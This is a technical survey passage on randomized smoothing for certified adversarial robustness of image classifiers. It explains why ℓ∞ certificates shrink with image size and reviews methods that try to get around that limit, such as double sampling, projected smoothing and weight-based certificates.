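Gaussian smoothing loses a factor of √d in the ℓ∞ norm because it has to certify a much larger ℓ2 ball. Cohen and colleagues suspected in 2019 that other kinds of noise would suit other norms, and this is true for some norms. Laplace noise, for example, gives good certificates in the ℓ1 norm. But three papers from early 2020 found, in different settings, that changing the noise distribution does not avoid the loss in the ℓ∞ norm. As images get larger, the certifiable radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d if the noise level stays fixed, and keeping the radius fixed requires noise that grows in proportion to √d.

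### Adding the same amount to every pixel

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, studied independent and identically distributed noise, in which each pixel value gets its own random draw from the same distribution. Suppose that this distribution is symmetric around zero with standard deviation σ. If the top label has probability p₁ under the noise and the runner-up has probability p₂, the largest ℓ∞ radius that anyone can certify from these two numbers is at most

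σ/(2√2 · √d) × (1/√(1 − p₁) + 1/√p₂).

With two classes, p₁ is p_A and p₂ is 1 − p_A, so the bound simplifies to σ/√(2d(1 − p_A)).

The proof uses a slight brightening of the whole image. Averaging over many pixels cancels most of the random noise but preserves a change of the same size in every pixel. On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, the average of the noise over all 150,528 pixel values has a standard deviation of 0.0013, about a third of one brightness level (1/255). Raising every pixel value by 8/255 shifts that average by 24 standard deviations, so a base classifier that used only average brightness would detect the change in practically every noisy copy.

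In the two-class case, the argument runs as follows:

1. Take a base classifier that adds up the differences between the noisy image and the original x. It answers A if the sum is below a threshold t, chosen so that A has probability p_A.
2. The sum of the noise has mean zero and standard deviation σ√d. By Chebyshev's inequality, a symmetric distribution has at most a share 1/(2k²) of its probability more than k standard deviations above the mean. The threshold t is therefore at most σ√d/√(2(1 − p_A)).
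3. Add ε to every pixel value. The centre of the distribution of sums moves up by dε.
4. Once dε exceeds t, the sum is above the threshold more than half the time, and the smoothed classifier changes its answer. A valid certificate therefore cannot extend beyond ε = t/d, which gives the bound.

Every certificate computed from p_A alone must allow for this base classifier, even though nobody would train one like it. The theorem therefore limits what one can prove from the vote. It does not cover noise that is correlated between pixels or that changes with the input.

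For other ℓp norms, the bound has d^(1/2 − 1/p) in place of √d. The exponent is zero for the ℓ2 norm, so the bound does not depend on image size in that case. The exponent is one quarter for ℓ4 and one half for ℓ∞.

### Noise that overlaps its own shifts

Correlated noise that adds the same random amount to every pixel can hide a uniform brightening, but it does not hide an attack that brightens half of the pixels and darkens the other half. Blum and colleagues used this observation to prove a bound for any noise distribution that does not depend on the input, whether or not the noise is correlated.

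The proof assumes a guarantee that holds for every base classifier. If the top label's share of the vote exceeds the runner-up's by more than some gap g, no perturbation of ℓ∞ size up to ε may change the smoothed classifier's answer. This is possible only if the noise distribution overlaps every copy of itself shifted by such a perturbation, with a total variation distance of at most g between them. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

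For example, suppose that a set S contains 95% of the noisy copies of x but only 3% of the noisy copies of x + v, where v is a permitted perturbation. The total variation distance between the two noisy distributions is then at least 0.92. Suppose also that the base classifier returns label A with probability 0.985 inside S and 0.485 outside it. At x, A gets 0.95 × 0.985 + 0.05 × 0.485, or 96% of the vote, which is a lead of 0.92 over the other label. At x + v, A gets 0.03 × 0.985 + 0.97 × 0.485, or 50%, so the two labels tie. A guarantee for every lead above 0.9 would therefore be false for this classifier.

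Blum and colleagues also prove a converse, that a label is safe whenever the total variation distance is less than half its lead. Overlap therefore determines whether a distribution can support certificates, up to a factor of two in the lead.

Their main theorem converts the overlap requirement into an amount of noise. If η is the noise vector, its mean squared length must satisfy

E‖η‖² ≥ (ε²d²/800) × (1 − g)/g².

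Dividing by d gives the average variance per pixel value, which must grow in proportion to d. The standard deviation must therefore grow in proportion to √d, as in the bound for independent noise.

The proof first considers the noise along a single direction, in which a perturbation of Euclidean length L shifts it. If the noise in that direction is rarely as large as L/2, the original and shifted noise hardly overlap. Chebyshev's inequality then shows that the mean square of the noise in that direction must be at least L²(1 − g)/8. When g is small, a stronger bound holds because no interval of length L can contain more than a share g of the noise, so the noise has to spread over many such intervals. Blum and colleagues combine the two bounds into a single, looser one, L²(1 − g)/(200g²).

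The next step is to find many directions in which a small ℓ∞ perturbation is long in the Euclidean sense. A perturbation that changes every pixel value by ε, up or down, has length ε√d. The proof needs a large set of such patterns at right angles to one another, and a doubling rule supplies them. Starting from the single number 1, replace each vector v by two vectors twice as long, (v, v) and (v, −v). Two doublings give four patterns for an image with four pixel values:

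- (1, 1, 1, 1)
- (1, −1, 1, −1)
- (1, 1, −1, −1)
- (1, −1, −1, 1)

Any two of these patterns agree in two positions and disagree in the other two, so they are at right angles. When d is a power of two, the rule gives d such patterns. Otherwise, the proof changes only as many pixels as the largest power of two below d, which is more than d/2, and leaves the rest unchanged.

By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of the noise is at least the sum of its squared components along these directions. There are about d directions, and the noise must have a mean square proportional to ε²d along each, so the total is proportional to ε²d². In the ℓ2 norm, a perturbation of size ε has length ε in every direction, so the total grows only in proportion to d, and a constant amount of noise per pixel is enough.

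Concentrating this noise in a few pixels does not help either. Deleting the noisiest pixel value leaves noise that must still overlap its own shifts, so the theorem applies again with d − 1 in place of d. By repeating this step, Blum and colleagues prove that at least 99% of the pixel values need variance proportional to ε²d. The guaranteed standard deviation shrinks with each deletion, falling to a tenth of its initial value when only 1% of the pixel values remain.

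They also conclude that independent noise must be heavy-tailed, meaning that very large values are more common than under a normal distribution. This does not follow if "heavy-tailed" has its usual meaning, because their inequality requires a high probability of exceeding some value s but does not constrain the distribution at every larger value. Gaussian noise with σ proportional to √d satisfies the inequality and has light tails.

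The theorem sets a minimum noise level but does not directly limit accuracy. Blum and colleagues infer that the noise will eventually dominate the useful information in an image, since pixel values have a fixed range. That inference needs a further argument about how much noise a classifier can tolerate.

### Useful smoothing

Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, regard a bound on noise alone as indirect evidence. They instead put a minimal accuracy requirement into the theorem, and they allow the noise distribution to vary with the input in any way at all. A smoothing scheme, in their sense, assigns to each image x a distribution q_x of noisy inputs. They call the scheme useful, with parameters ε, s and ℓ, if it meets two conditions:

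- Robustness: if a label gets at least a share 1/2 + s of the vote at x, it still gets at least half of the vote at every image closer to x than ε. This must hold for every base classifier.
- Accuracy: for any two images at least a distance 1 apart, there is some base classifier whose vote for a label differs between them by at least ℓ.

Without the accuracy condition, extremely wide noise would make robustness easy. All images would look alike, so the smoothed classifier would give nearly the same answer everywhere and every label would be robust. The accuracy condition excludes such schemes by requiring that at least one base classifier, not necessarily the one in use, can still tell distant images apart under the noise.

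The main theorem states that there are universal constants c and K such that, if s/ℓ is less than c, every useful scheme has

ε ≤ K (s/ℓ)^(1/4) / C₂.

C₂, the cotype constant of the norm, measures how short a sum of vectors can be when each is given a random plus or minus sign. It is the largest factor by which the sum can fall short, on average over the signs, of the length it would have if vectors of the same lengths were at right angles in the ℓ2 norm. For d vectors of length 1 at right angles, that ℓ2 length is always √d. In the ℓ∞ norm, if each of the d vectors changes a different pixel value by 1, the sum changes every pixel value by 1 up or down, so its length is only 1. C₂ is therefore at least √d for the ℓ∞ norm, and ε can be at most a constant times 1/√d.

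A rough calculation shows how this limits smoothing. Changing one pixel value by 1 moves the image a distance of 1, so the accuracy condition requires the distribution of noisy inputs to change by at least ℓ in total variation distance. Changing all d pixel values by 1, with random signs, would change the distribution by about ℓ√d if the individual changes added up like vectors at right angles. In the ℓ∞ norm, this whole perturbation still has size 1, so about 1/ε steps of size ε are enough to make it. Robustness limits the change in distribution at each step to 2s, so the total change is at most about 2s/ε. For this to reach ℓ√d, ε must be at most about 2s/(ℓ√d).

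This calculation is not a proof, because total variation distance never exceeds 1, whereas ℓ√d can be far greater. Yang and colleagues deal with this by mapping the distributions to points in a Euclidean space. They then use known results about such maps to replace the map from images to points with a linear one, for which lengths do add up as described. The final bound contains the fourth root of s/ℓ instead of s/ℓ, but it depends on d in the same way. The proof does not assume that the noise at one image is a shifted copy of the noise at another, so it also covers schemes that choose σ separately for each image.

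The proof requires s/ℓ to be at most 1/162. Since ℓ is a difference between two probabilities, it is at most 1, so s can be at most about 0.006. The theorem therefore applies only to schemes that protect every label whose share of the vote reaches a threshold of at most about 50.6%. A scheme that guarantees a radius only for labels with 99% of the vote has s = 0.49, so the theorem as stated does not limit that radius. The bounds of Kumar et al. and Blum et al. do cover such confident votes, but only for noise that is the same at every image.

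Yang and colleagues point out two other limits of the theorem. It concerns two-class problems, although it extends to current multi-class certificates because these use only the two leading labels. It also assumes that the certificate uses only the base classifier's vote.

### Why Gaussian noise is hard to beat

Gaussian smoothing achieves the largest ℓ∞ radius that these theorems allow, up to a constant factor. Dividing its ℓ2 radius by √d gives an ℓ∞ radius of σΦ⁻¹(p_A)/√d, which shrinks at the same rate as the upper bounds as d grows. Gaussian smoothing also meets the definition of useful smoothing. With σ = 1, for example, two images a distance 1 apart in the ℓ∞ norm are at least that far apart in the ℓ2 norm, so the distributions of their noisy copies have a total variation distance of at least 0.38, whatever the image size.

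For independent noise, that constant is usually close to 1 on large images. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent draws from a fixed distribution with finite variance approaches a normal distribution. Using the normal distribution in step 2 of the brightening argument gives a limit of σΦ⁻¹(p_A)/√d, exactly the Gaussian radius. With 150,528 draws the approximation is very good, unless the noise is zero in almost every pixel and huge in a few. Chebyshev's inequality gives a looser bound because it also covers sums that are nearly always small and very occasionally enormous. At p_A = 0.99, its bound is 7.1σ/√d, about three times the Gaussian radius of 2.3σ/√d.

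Some independent noise is far worse than Gaussian noise. Kumar and colleagues found that the radius shrinks as 1/d for noise spread uniformly over a cube, and a formula in the paper by Blum and colleagues shows how severe this is. If each pixel value gets uniform noise between −r and r, shifting every value by ε gives a total variation distance of

1 − (1 − ε/2r)^d.

With p_A = 0.99, certification requires this distance to be below 0.49. On ImageNet at ε = 8/255, r would have to be about 3,500, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2,000. It would have to be this large because uniform noise has sharp edges. A single pixel value outside the original range is enough to reveal the shift, and with a much smaller r, at least one of the 150,528 values would nearly always fall outside it.

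Yang and colleagues also looked for the best shape of noise. They compared densities whose contours enclose the same volumes, using images whose correct label barely wins the vote. The best contours for these images form a Wulff crystal, the shape that minimizes a crystal's surface energy for a given volume. Against ℓ1 perturbations, this shape is a cube. On ImageNet, uniform noise in a cube gave 49% certified accuracy at an ℓ1 radius of 1.0, compared with 40% for Laplace noise.

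For ℓ∞ perturbations, the crystal is a rhombus in two dimensions and a twelve-sided solid in three. In high dimensions it is too complicated to sample from easily, but a sphere performs almost as well. Gaussian noise already has spherical contours, so changing the shape would help little. In CIFAR-10 tests against ℓ∞ perturbations, distributions with spherical contours gave higher certified accuracy than those whose contours were cubes or cross-polytopes (ℓ1 balls).

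### Two related limits

*Completing the Picture* (Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2021) extended the bounds to noise that need not be independent between pixels. Its ℓ2 result covers every continuous distribution that gives η and −η the same density. If a ball of radius R around the image contains a share p_A/(1 − 5×10⁻⁷) of the noisy copies, which is slightly more than p_A, then the certified ℓ2 radius is less than 5R/√d.

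The proof uses the fact that nearly all of a high-dimensional ball lies close to any plane through its centre. Only about 5×10⁻⁷ of the ball lies further than 5R/√d from the plane on a given side. The proof takes a base classifier that outputs A everywhere in the ball except the small cap beyond that distance. For a suitable direction of the cap, A has probability at least p_A. Moving the image 5R/√d towards the cap puts the cap's flat boundary through the centre of the noise. By symmetry, at most half of the noisy copies are then on the side where the classifier outputs A, so A loses its majority.

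*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) interprets this bound as showing that the certified ℓ2 radius diminishes as d grows. That is true only if the length of the noise vector stays fixed. With Gaussian noise of fixed σ, R is about σ√d, so the bound is about 5σ for any image size. The actual radius at p_A = 0.99 is 2.3σ. The numerical comparison on a poster by Wu and colleagues accordingly uses σ = 1/√d, which keeps the noise length near 1.

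For the ℓ∞ norm, the proof covers only spherically symmetric noise, whose density depends only on the length of the noise vector. The bound becomes 5R/d, or about 5σ/√d for Gaussian noise, which is the same rate as before.

Hayes (2020), in *Extensions and limitations of randomized smoothing for robustness guarantees*, tried matching the noise to the norm. To certify ℓp perturbations, the method draws each pixel's noise from a density proportional to exp(−|z/σ|^p), where σ is now a width parameter instead of a standard deviation. This is a bell curve for p = 2 and approaches a flat distribution between −σ and σ as p increases. The certificate limits the KL divergence between the shifted noise and the original. For p = 4 and two classes, it covers a perturbation δ if

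‖δ‖₄⁴/σ⁴ + 2.03 ‖δ‖₂²/σ² ≤ −log(2√(p_A(1 − p_A))).

The second term brings back the dependence on image size, because a perturbation's squared ℓ2 norm can be up to √d times its squared ℓ4 norm. With p_A = 0.99, the inequality certifies an ℓ4 ball of radius 0.12σ on CIFAR-10 and 0.045σ on ImageNet. The radii differ by a factor of the fourth root of 49 because ImageNet images have 49 times as many pixel values. This agrees with the rate that Kumar and colleagues proved for the ℓ4 norm. Hayes reports larger ℓ4 radii in experiments, but requires the perturbation's ℓ2 norm to be within the same limit, so those certificates cover only an ℓ2 ball.

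Hayes proves that the radius from this method tends to zero as p increases, unless σ grows without limit. As p increases, the noise approaches a uniform distribution over a cube. Any shift then moves part of the cube outside the original, which makes the KL divergence infinite and reduces the certified radius to zero. The result concerns this certificate, not smoothing in general, and a certificate based on total variation distance still gives uniform noise a tiny positive radius.

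### ImageNet at 8/255

The constants in these bounds affect how much noise they require. For ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels and ε = 8/255, ε√d is 12.17. With p_A = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 2.33, so Gaussian certification needs σ = 12.17/2.33, or about 5.2. The bound of Kumar and colleagues requires σ to be at least 12.17 × √0.02, or about 1.7.

The bound of Blum and colleagues depends on the gap g. With g = 0.9, the root-mean-square noise per pixel value must be at least 12.17 × √(0.1/800)/0.9, or about 0.15. In a two-class problem, a gap of 0.9 corresponds to p_A = 0.95. For p_A = 0.99, the gap is 0.98 and the bound falls to 0.06. The next table compares the four requirements at the same confidence. The entries for Wu and colleagues assume that the length of the noise vector is almost constant, as it is for Gaussian noise.

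| p_A | Gap g | Gaussian certificate | Kumar and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | Blum and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 18.0 | 8.6 | 2.4 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 7.4 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 0.15 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 0.06 |

The Gaussian column gives an amount of noise that is sufficient, and the other columns give lower bounds for each type of distribution. The true minimum for each type lies between the two. For independent noise, the central limit theorem puts this minimum close to the Gaussian figure, far above the lower bound of 1.7.

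Much of the gap in the last column comes from simplifications in the proof. Blum and colleagues state that they did not try to optimise their constants. For large g, the bound L²(1 − g)/8 is much stronger than the combined bound in their theorem. The proof also assumes only d/2 perpendicular patterns, whereas the doubling rule gives 131,072 for ImageNet, or 87% of d. With the stronger bound and all 131,072 patterns, the same argument requires noise of about 1.2 at g = 0.9 instead of 0.15, and about 0.5 at g = 0.98.

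All four requirements double when the width and height of an image double. The theorems of 2020 prove this growth, but not the image size at which the noise exceeds the range of pixel values. At a radius of 8/255, Gaussian certification with p_A = 0.99 needs σ = 1 when a colour image is about 43 pixels wide. The bound of Kumar and colleagues reaches 1 at a width of about 130 pixels, and the published bound of Blum and colleagues, with g = 0.9, reaches it at about 1,480 pixels.

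For ImageNet, that published bound allows σ = 0.25, and the diffusion-denoised BEiT classifier has a clean accuracy of 82.8% at that noise level. The bound therefore does not rule out accurate smoothing at 8/255 on images of this size. The figure of 5.2 is a much more serious obstacle because it applies to the noise people use, and nearly as strictly to any other independent noise of an ordinary shape.

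## Whether growing noise must destroy accuracy

The theorems of 2020 are often taken to mean that smoothing cannot be accurate on large images. That conclusion needs three premises:

1. A certificate must hold for every base classifier that could have produced the observed vote shares.
2. To certify a fixed ℓ∞ radius for all of those classifiers, the noise level has to grow in proportion to √d.
3. Noise of that size erases the information that separates the classes.

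The proofs in the previous section show that the noise grows under each theorem's conditions, but not that it makes the classes indistinguishable. Some certificates also do not need to cover every base classifier.

Blum and colleagues only infer the loss of information from the fixed range of pixel values, but later papers sometimes cite it as proven. For example, Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022) write in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* that Blum's group has shown that the necessary variance leads to a trivial classifier. But the range of a single pixel doesn't determine how much noise a classifier can tolerate, because the classifier can combine many pixels.

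### More pixels can absorb more noise

Cohen and colleagues proved that any smoothed classifier for small images yields one for images twice as wide and twice as high, with the same predictions and twice the certified ℓ2 radius. The construction applies to a large image whose 2-by-2 blocks of pixels average to the small image:

1. Add noise to the large image at twice the original level, 2σ instead of σ.
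2. Average each 2-by-2 block. The average of four independent draws with standard deviation 2σ has standard deviation σ, so the result is the small image with noise of level σ.
3. Pass the result to the original base classifier, which returns each label exactly as often as before.

The top-class probability p_A stays the same while the noise level σ doubles, so the ℓ2 radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) doubles too. The number of pixel values d is now four times as large, so √d also doubles, and dividing the ℓ2 radius by √d gives the same ℓ∞ radius as before. The noise has grown at the rate the theorems require without changing accuracy.

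The argument also works for larger blocks. The 2019 CIFAR-10 classifier with σ = 0.25 has a clean accuracy of 77% and certifies 42% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Applied to enlarged versions of the same images, it would keep both accuracies with these settings:

| Image width | √d | σ | ℓ2 radius | ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 55.4 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2.3/255 |
| 64 | 110.9 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.3/255 |
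| 128 | 221.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.3/255 |
| 224 | 388.0 | 1.75 | 3.5 | 2.3/255 |

In the last row, the noise level exceeds the whole range of pixel values. A single noisy pixel carries almost no information about the image, but the average of 49 carries as much as one pixel of the small image at σ = 0.25.

For a given set of pictures, then, accuracy at a fixed ℓ∞ radius need never fall as the resolution rises, because the classifier can always average back down. This rules out a collapse caused by dimension alone. What does limit accuracy is the size of the ℓ∞ budget ε. Suppose an image is n pixels wide and σ is just high enough to certify ε at a given p_A. After averaging down to a width of m pixels, the remaining noise has standard deviation

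ε√3 · m / Φ⁻¹(p_A),

where √3 comes from the three colour channels. The original width n has cancelled out. For ε = 8/255 and p_A = 0.99, the remaining noise is 0.19 at a width of 8 pixels, 0.37 at 16, 0.75 at 32 and 1.5 at 64. Coarse shapes survive at any resolution and fine detail does not, so the loss of accuracy depends on how much fine detail the task requires.

### Which differences have to survive the noise

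Yang and colleagues included an accuracy condition in their theorem, so their result might seem to supply the missing step. The condition requires that some base classifier can still distinguish noisy copies of any two images at least 1 apart in the ℓ∞ norm. They call this assumption very mild because, if it fails for two images, no classifier can separate them after smoothing.

However, two images are already 1 apart if a single pixel value is 0 in one and 1 in the other. For two known and equally likely images x and x′, the best possible test identifies a noisy copy correctly with probability

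Φ(‖x − x′‖/2σ),

where ‖x − x′‖ is the Euclidean distance. For a difference in one pixel value, this distance is 1 at every resolution. At σ = 5.2, the level needed for 8/255 on ImageNet with p_A = 0.99, the test succeeds 54% of the time. Its success rate approaches 50% as images get larger and σ grows with √d, so the accuracy condition fails. A photo classifier can do without it, since changing one pixel value does not turn a dog into a cat.

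Photographs of different classes usually differ in most of their pixels. If ρ is the root-mean-square difference per pixel value, their Euclidean distance is ρ√d. When σ is just high enough to certify ε, the factor √d cancels and the test succeeds with probability

Φ(ρ Φ⁻¹(p_A)/2ε).

For ρ = 0.1, ε = 8/255 and p_A = 0.99, this is 99.99% at any resolution. If the accuracy condition covered only pairs with ρ above some fixed value, Gaussian noise growing with √d would meet both of Yang's conditions at a fixed ℓ∞ radius. The theorem therefore depends on the accuracy condition covering even pairs with the most localised differences.

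Some tasks do depend on small details. A mark that covers 1% of the image and differs from its background by 0.5 gives ρ = 0.05, and the test detects it 97% of the time. If the mark covers 0.1% of the image, the test detects it 72% of the time. Neither rate falls as resolution increases, as long as the mark covers the same fraction of the image. But telling two known images apart is much easier than classifying an unfamiliar photograph, so these rates show only that the information survives the noise, and a trained network may be unable to use it.

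### Photographs at a fixed resolution

At a fixed image size, the amount of noise matters rather than its growth rate, and the case that the noise destroys accuracy is strong. On ImageNet at 224 by 224, certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 requires a σ of at least 3.2, even if all 100,000 votes agree. At σ = 1.0, clean accuracy has fallen to 44% for the 2019 ResNet-50 and 60% for BEiT with a diffusion denoiser. Useful accuracy at more than three times that noise level seems very unlikely.

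The extra pixels in real datasets also help less than the averaging argument might suggest. At σ = 1.0, the 2019 classifiers had almost the same clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 (47%) and ImageNet (44%). ImageNet images are seven times as wide, so ImageNet classifiers should have tolerated seven times as much noise if the additional pixels merely repeated the same content. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) likewise observe in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* that the correct label's share of the vote is almost constant across datasets. As images get larger, the certified ℓ2 radius therefore stays about the same and the ℓ∞ radius shrinks.

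The comparison does not isolate the effect of redundancy, because ImageNet also has a hundred times as many classes as CIFAR-10. Many of them, such as dog breeds, differ in fine detail, so some of the additional pixels carry information needed to tell them apart. When Blum and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images and kept the task the same, the certified ℓ∞ accuracies hardly changed. The evidence therefore supports a large loss of accuracy on ImageNet at 8/255, but does not show that higher resolution causes it.

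### What the votes leave out

Even where the necessary noise would ruin accuracy, it is necessary because the certificate uses only vote shares. Consider a base classifier that looks at a single pixel value and answers A if it is above 0.5. If the value is 0.9 in the clean image, an attacker has to change it by 0.4, so the true ℓ∞ radius is 0.4. With σ = 0.5, label A gets 79% of the vote, and the standard formula gives the correct ℓ2 radius of 0.4. Converting this to an ℓ∞ radius by dividing by √d gives 0.001 for ImageNet.

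The classifier from the brightening argument, which adds up all the pixel values, could give A the same 79% of the votes, yet changing every value by just over 0.001 would overturn its answer. Because the vote shares are identical, a certificate based on them alone has to hold for the more fragile classifier. More information about the base classifier could rule out the fragile one.

Yang and colleagues mention a "full-information" method by Dvijotham and colleagues as one way around their theorem. It computes many moments of the base classifier's output, which describe the distribution in more detail than p_A does, and uses them in an optimisation problem. The method is 100 times slower than those that use p_A alone, and Ettedgui and colleagues describe its certificates as only slightly better.

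Another approach also measures how quickly the vote share changes as the image moves. For p_A = 0.9, the half-space in the standard proof has a slope of about 0.18/σ, the steepest possible. A smaller measured slope rules out the half-space and allows a larger radius. The slope is hard to measure because it has a component for every pixel value. With 100,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet image, the random error in a straightforward estimate has a length of about 0.37/σ, twice the largest possible slope. Li and colleagues call the gains from this approach relatively marginal and say that it takes many samples. According to Ettedgui and colleagues, all the higher derivatives at one image would in theory determine the smoothed classifier completely, but computing even the first derivatives takes an extremely large amount of computation.

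### Probing with several kinds of noise

Ettedgui and colleagues propose using one noise distribution to predict the label and others to examine the base classifier. The additional distributions affect only the certificate, so clean accuracy stays the same.

Their main example uses noise spread evenly over an ℓ2 ball around the image, and a base classifier that is wrong only inside a narrow cone with its tip at the image. Almost every noisy copy gets the right label, both before and after a perturbation. But the standard certificate uses no information about points outside the original ball, so it must count them all as mislabelled. If the perturbation is a fixed fraction of the ball's radius, nearly all of the shifted ball lies outside the original one in high dimensions. The share of votes that the certificate guarantees therefore tends to zero as the dimension d grows, while the true share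 stays close to 1. A fixed ℓ∞ budget with fixed noise per pixel meets this condition, because the perturbation's ℓ2 length and the ball's radius both grow with √d.

To look for such cases in practice, they tested three CIFAR-10 networks trained with uniform noise. They proved that the standard certificate cannot be optimal at an image if the correct label's share of the vote rises as the ball gets larger. When they increased the ball's radius by 0.05, the share rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images. The certificates for these images are therefore too small, but the test does not measure by how much.

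They also proved that using enough noise distributions can bring the certificate as close as desired to the true worst case. The proof divides the input space into small cubes and measures the vote in each, so the number of distributions grows exponentially with the input dimension d. Splitting the range of each CIFAR-10 pixel value in half would already give about 10⁹²⁵ cubes. Prior knowledge of the decision boundary can greatly reduce the number of distributions needed. If the boundary is known to be a cone with its tip at a given point, two distributions are enough to find its angle. The paper does not build a working certificate for real networks, and it identifies finding the worst-case decision boundary as the main obstacle.

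### Double sampling

Li and colleagues built a practical method that uses two vote shares. One comes from the noise used for prediction, and the other from a second distribution, such as the same noise restricted to a ball of radius T around the image. The certificate then has to cover only base classifiers that match both shares.

The certified ℓ2 radius can provably grow with √d if the base classifier has a "concentration property". This means that the classifier correctly labels every noisy copy within a ball around the input, except for a set of zero volume, and that the ball contains a fixed share of ordinary Gaussian noise. For large enough d, the certified radius is then at least 0.02σ√d, which corresponds to a constant ℓ∞ radius of 0.02σ. At σ = 0.5, this is about 2.6/255 for all sufficiently large images.

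The proof needs a special noise distribution. Gaussian noise on ImageNet with σ = 0.5 almost always has a length close to 194, with a standard deviation of 0.35. The method's noise has the same root-mean-square length, but its length varies far more, with a standard deviation of about 48. The argument then works as follows, for a ball that contains half of the Gaussian noise:

1. The ball has a radius of about 194, and the base classifier is right everywhere inside it.
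2. The method's noise is more often shorter than its root-mean-square length than longer, so about 57% of the noisy copies fall inside the ball.
3. A perturbation δ increases the typical squared distance of the noisy copies from the original image by ‖δ‖². Because their distances vary so much, more than half stay inside the ball until ‖δ‖ reaches about 55.
4. Up to that point, the correct label keeps its majority.

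With Gaussian noise, a perturbation of length 55 would push almost every noisy copy out of the ball. Li and colleagues prove that ordinary Gaussian noise cannot give the same growth.

At σ = 0.5, the concentration property can hold exactly only for ordinary photographs of one class. No two images are more than 388 apart, so the balls around any two such photographs overlap. If the photographs belonged to different classes, the base classifier would have to give two labels to each point in the overlap. Sampling would hardly ever reveal this conflict, because so few noisy copies land there.

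A finite sample cannot confirm the property either. Even if every sampled copy is labelled correctly, the certificate must allow for a small share of mistakes in the worst possible places. In simulations, Li and colleagues found that this allowance quickly suppressed the √d growth, but the certified radius still exceeded the standard one and kept increasing with the number of samples. They found the same in a test on 100 ImageNet images, and report consistent gains over standard certificates with 100,000 samples. Double sampling improves certificates in practice, but the constant ℓ∞ radius remains a theoretical result.

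### Discarding noisy copies

*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that the usual formula is invalid when we discard noisy copies that are hard for the network to classify and count votes only among the rest. Discarding them raises the winning label's share. Suppose a filter discards nine out of ten copies and one label wins 90% of the remaining votes. Only 9% of the original copies then support that label. A perturbation changes which copies pass the filter as well as how the network labels them, so the 90% share can change much faster than the standard proof allows.

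They proved that the labels' shares of the retained copies do not by themselves guarantee any positive radius. A valid certificate can instead use each label's share of all copies, retained or not. In the example, the two leading labels have 9% and 1% of all copies, which gives a radius of 0.49σ. Inserting the leading label's 90% share of retained copies into the usual formula would give 1.28σ.

The error is large in practice. One test on CIFAR-10 used a published network at σ = 0.25 and a filter that kept only confident predictions. The invalid formula gave 60.1% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, while the valid certificate gave 32.0% and ordinary smoothing without a filter gave 39.2%. In a sample of 128 images, the researchers confirmed 12 label changes inside the supposedly certified radius.

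Certificates can be larger if the filter's shape limits how widely the retained copies can spread. For one such filter, a certificate based on this limit covered 892 of 2,000 images at a radius of 0.2, compared with 725 for the certificate based on shares of all copies and 948 for ordinary smoothing. Double sampling avoids the problem because all noisy copies vote, and the restricted share is only additional evidence about the base classifier.

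### Projecting the image first

Averaging blocks of pixels removes the variation within each block. Other methods learn which variation to remove. *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations* (2020), for example, observes that natural images lie close to a low-dimensional subspace and proposes adding noise only within it.

Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, keep only an image's first p principal components, the directions in which the training images vary most. They add Gaussian noise to these p coordinates, reconstruct an image and classify it. If the standard formula gives a radius R for the noisy coordinates, no perturbation whose projection onto the kept directions has length at most R can change the label. Changes in the other directions can be as large as the pixel range allows.

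The paper proves a lower bound on the volume of this region. With 450 of the 3,072 directions on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 85.8%, two points lower than with ordinary smoothing. The median certified volume was 10¹²⁰² times as large, which is a factor of about 2.5 in each of the 3,072 directions. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, clean accuracy was 91.4%, compared with 92.6% for ordinary smoothing, and the gain in volume was even larger.

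The projection hardly increases the guaranteed ℓ∞ radius. Photographs vary largely in overall brightness, so the projection retains nearly all of a change that brightens every pixel by ε. The projected change still has length about ε√d, and the guaranteed ℓ∞ radius is still about R/√d. Even the best choice of p directions could not raise the radius above R/√p, because a random pattern of ±ε changes has a projection with mean squared length ε²p. For p = 450 on CIFAR-10, the radius could grow by a factor of at most 2.6.

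The additional volume includes real attacks. Pfrommer and colleagues attacked an unprotected network using only directions in which images vary little. These attacks succeeded about as often as ordinary ones when given about four times the usual ℓ∞ budget, and the projection makes them harmless. Computing the volume bound added about 16 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and needed more memory than the researchers had for ImageNet, but checking whether a particular perturbation lies within the region is easy.

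### Reading the weights

Deterministic certificates do not have to cover every base classifier with the same votes, because they start from the weights of one particular network. For a linear classifier with two classes and score w·x + b, a change of at most ε in each pixel value moves the score by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, ‖w‖₁. The exact ℓ∞ radius is therefore

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖₁.

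Smoothing followed by norm conversion gives a radius of |w·x + b|/(√d‖w‖₂), where ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length of w. This equals the exact radius only when all the weights have the same absolute value. For the classifier that looks at one pixel value, the radius computed directly from the weights is 0.4, while smoothing certifies 0.001.

Bound propagation and SortNet extend this reasoning to deep networks. The theorems about noise do not apply to these proofs, because they involve no vote.

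Methods that use a network's weights to bound its behaviour around a particular image have drawbacks too. Cohen and colleagues point out that these methods assume a specific architecture or need extensive customisation for each new one. Keeping the bounds tight also lowers accuracy, and on ImageNet at 1/255 smoothing does better than these methods even after the norm conversion.
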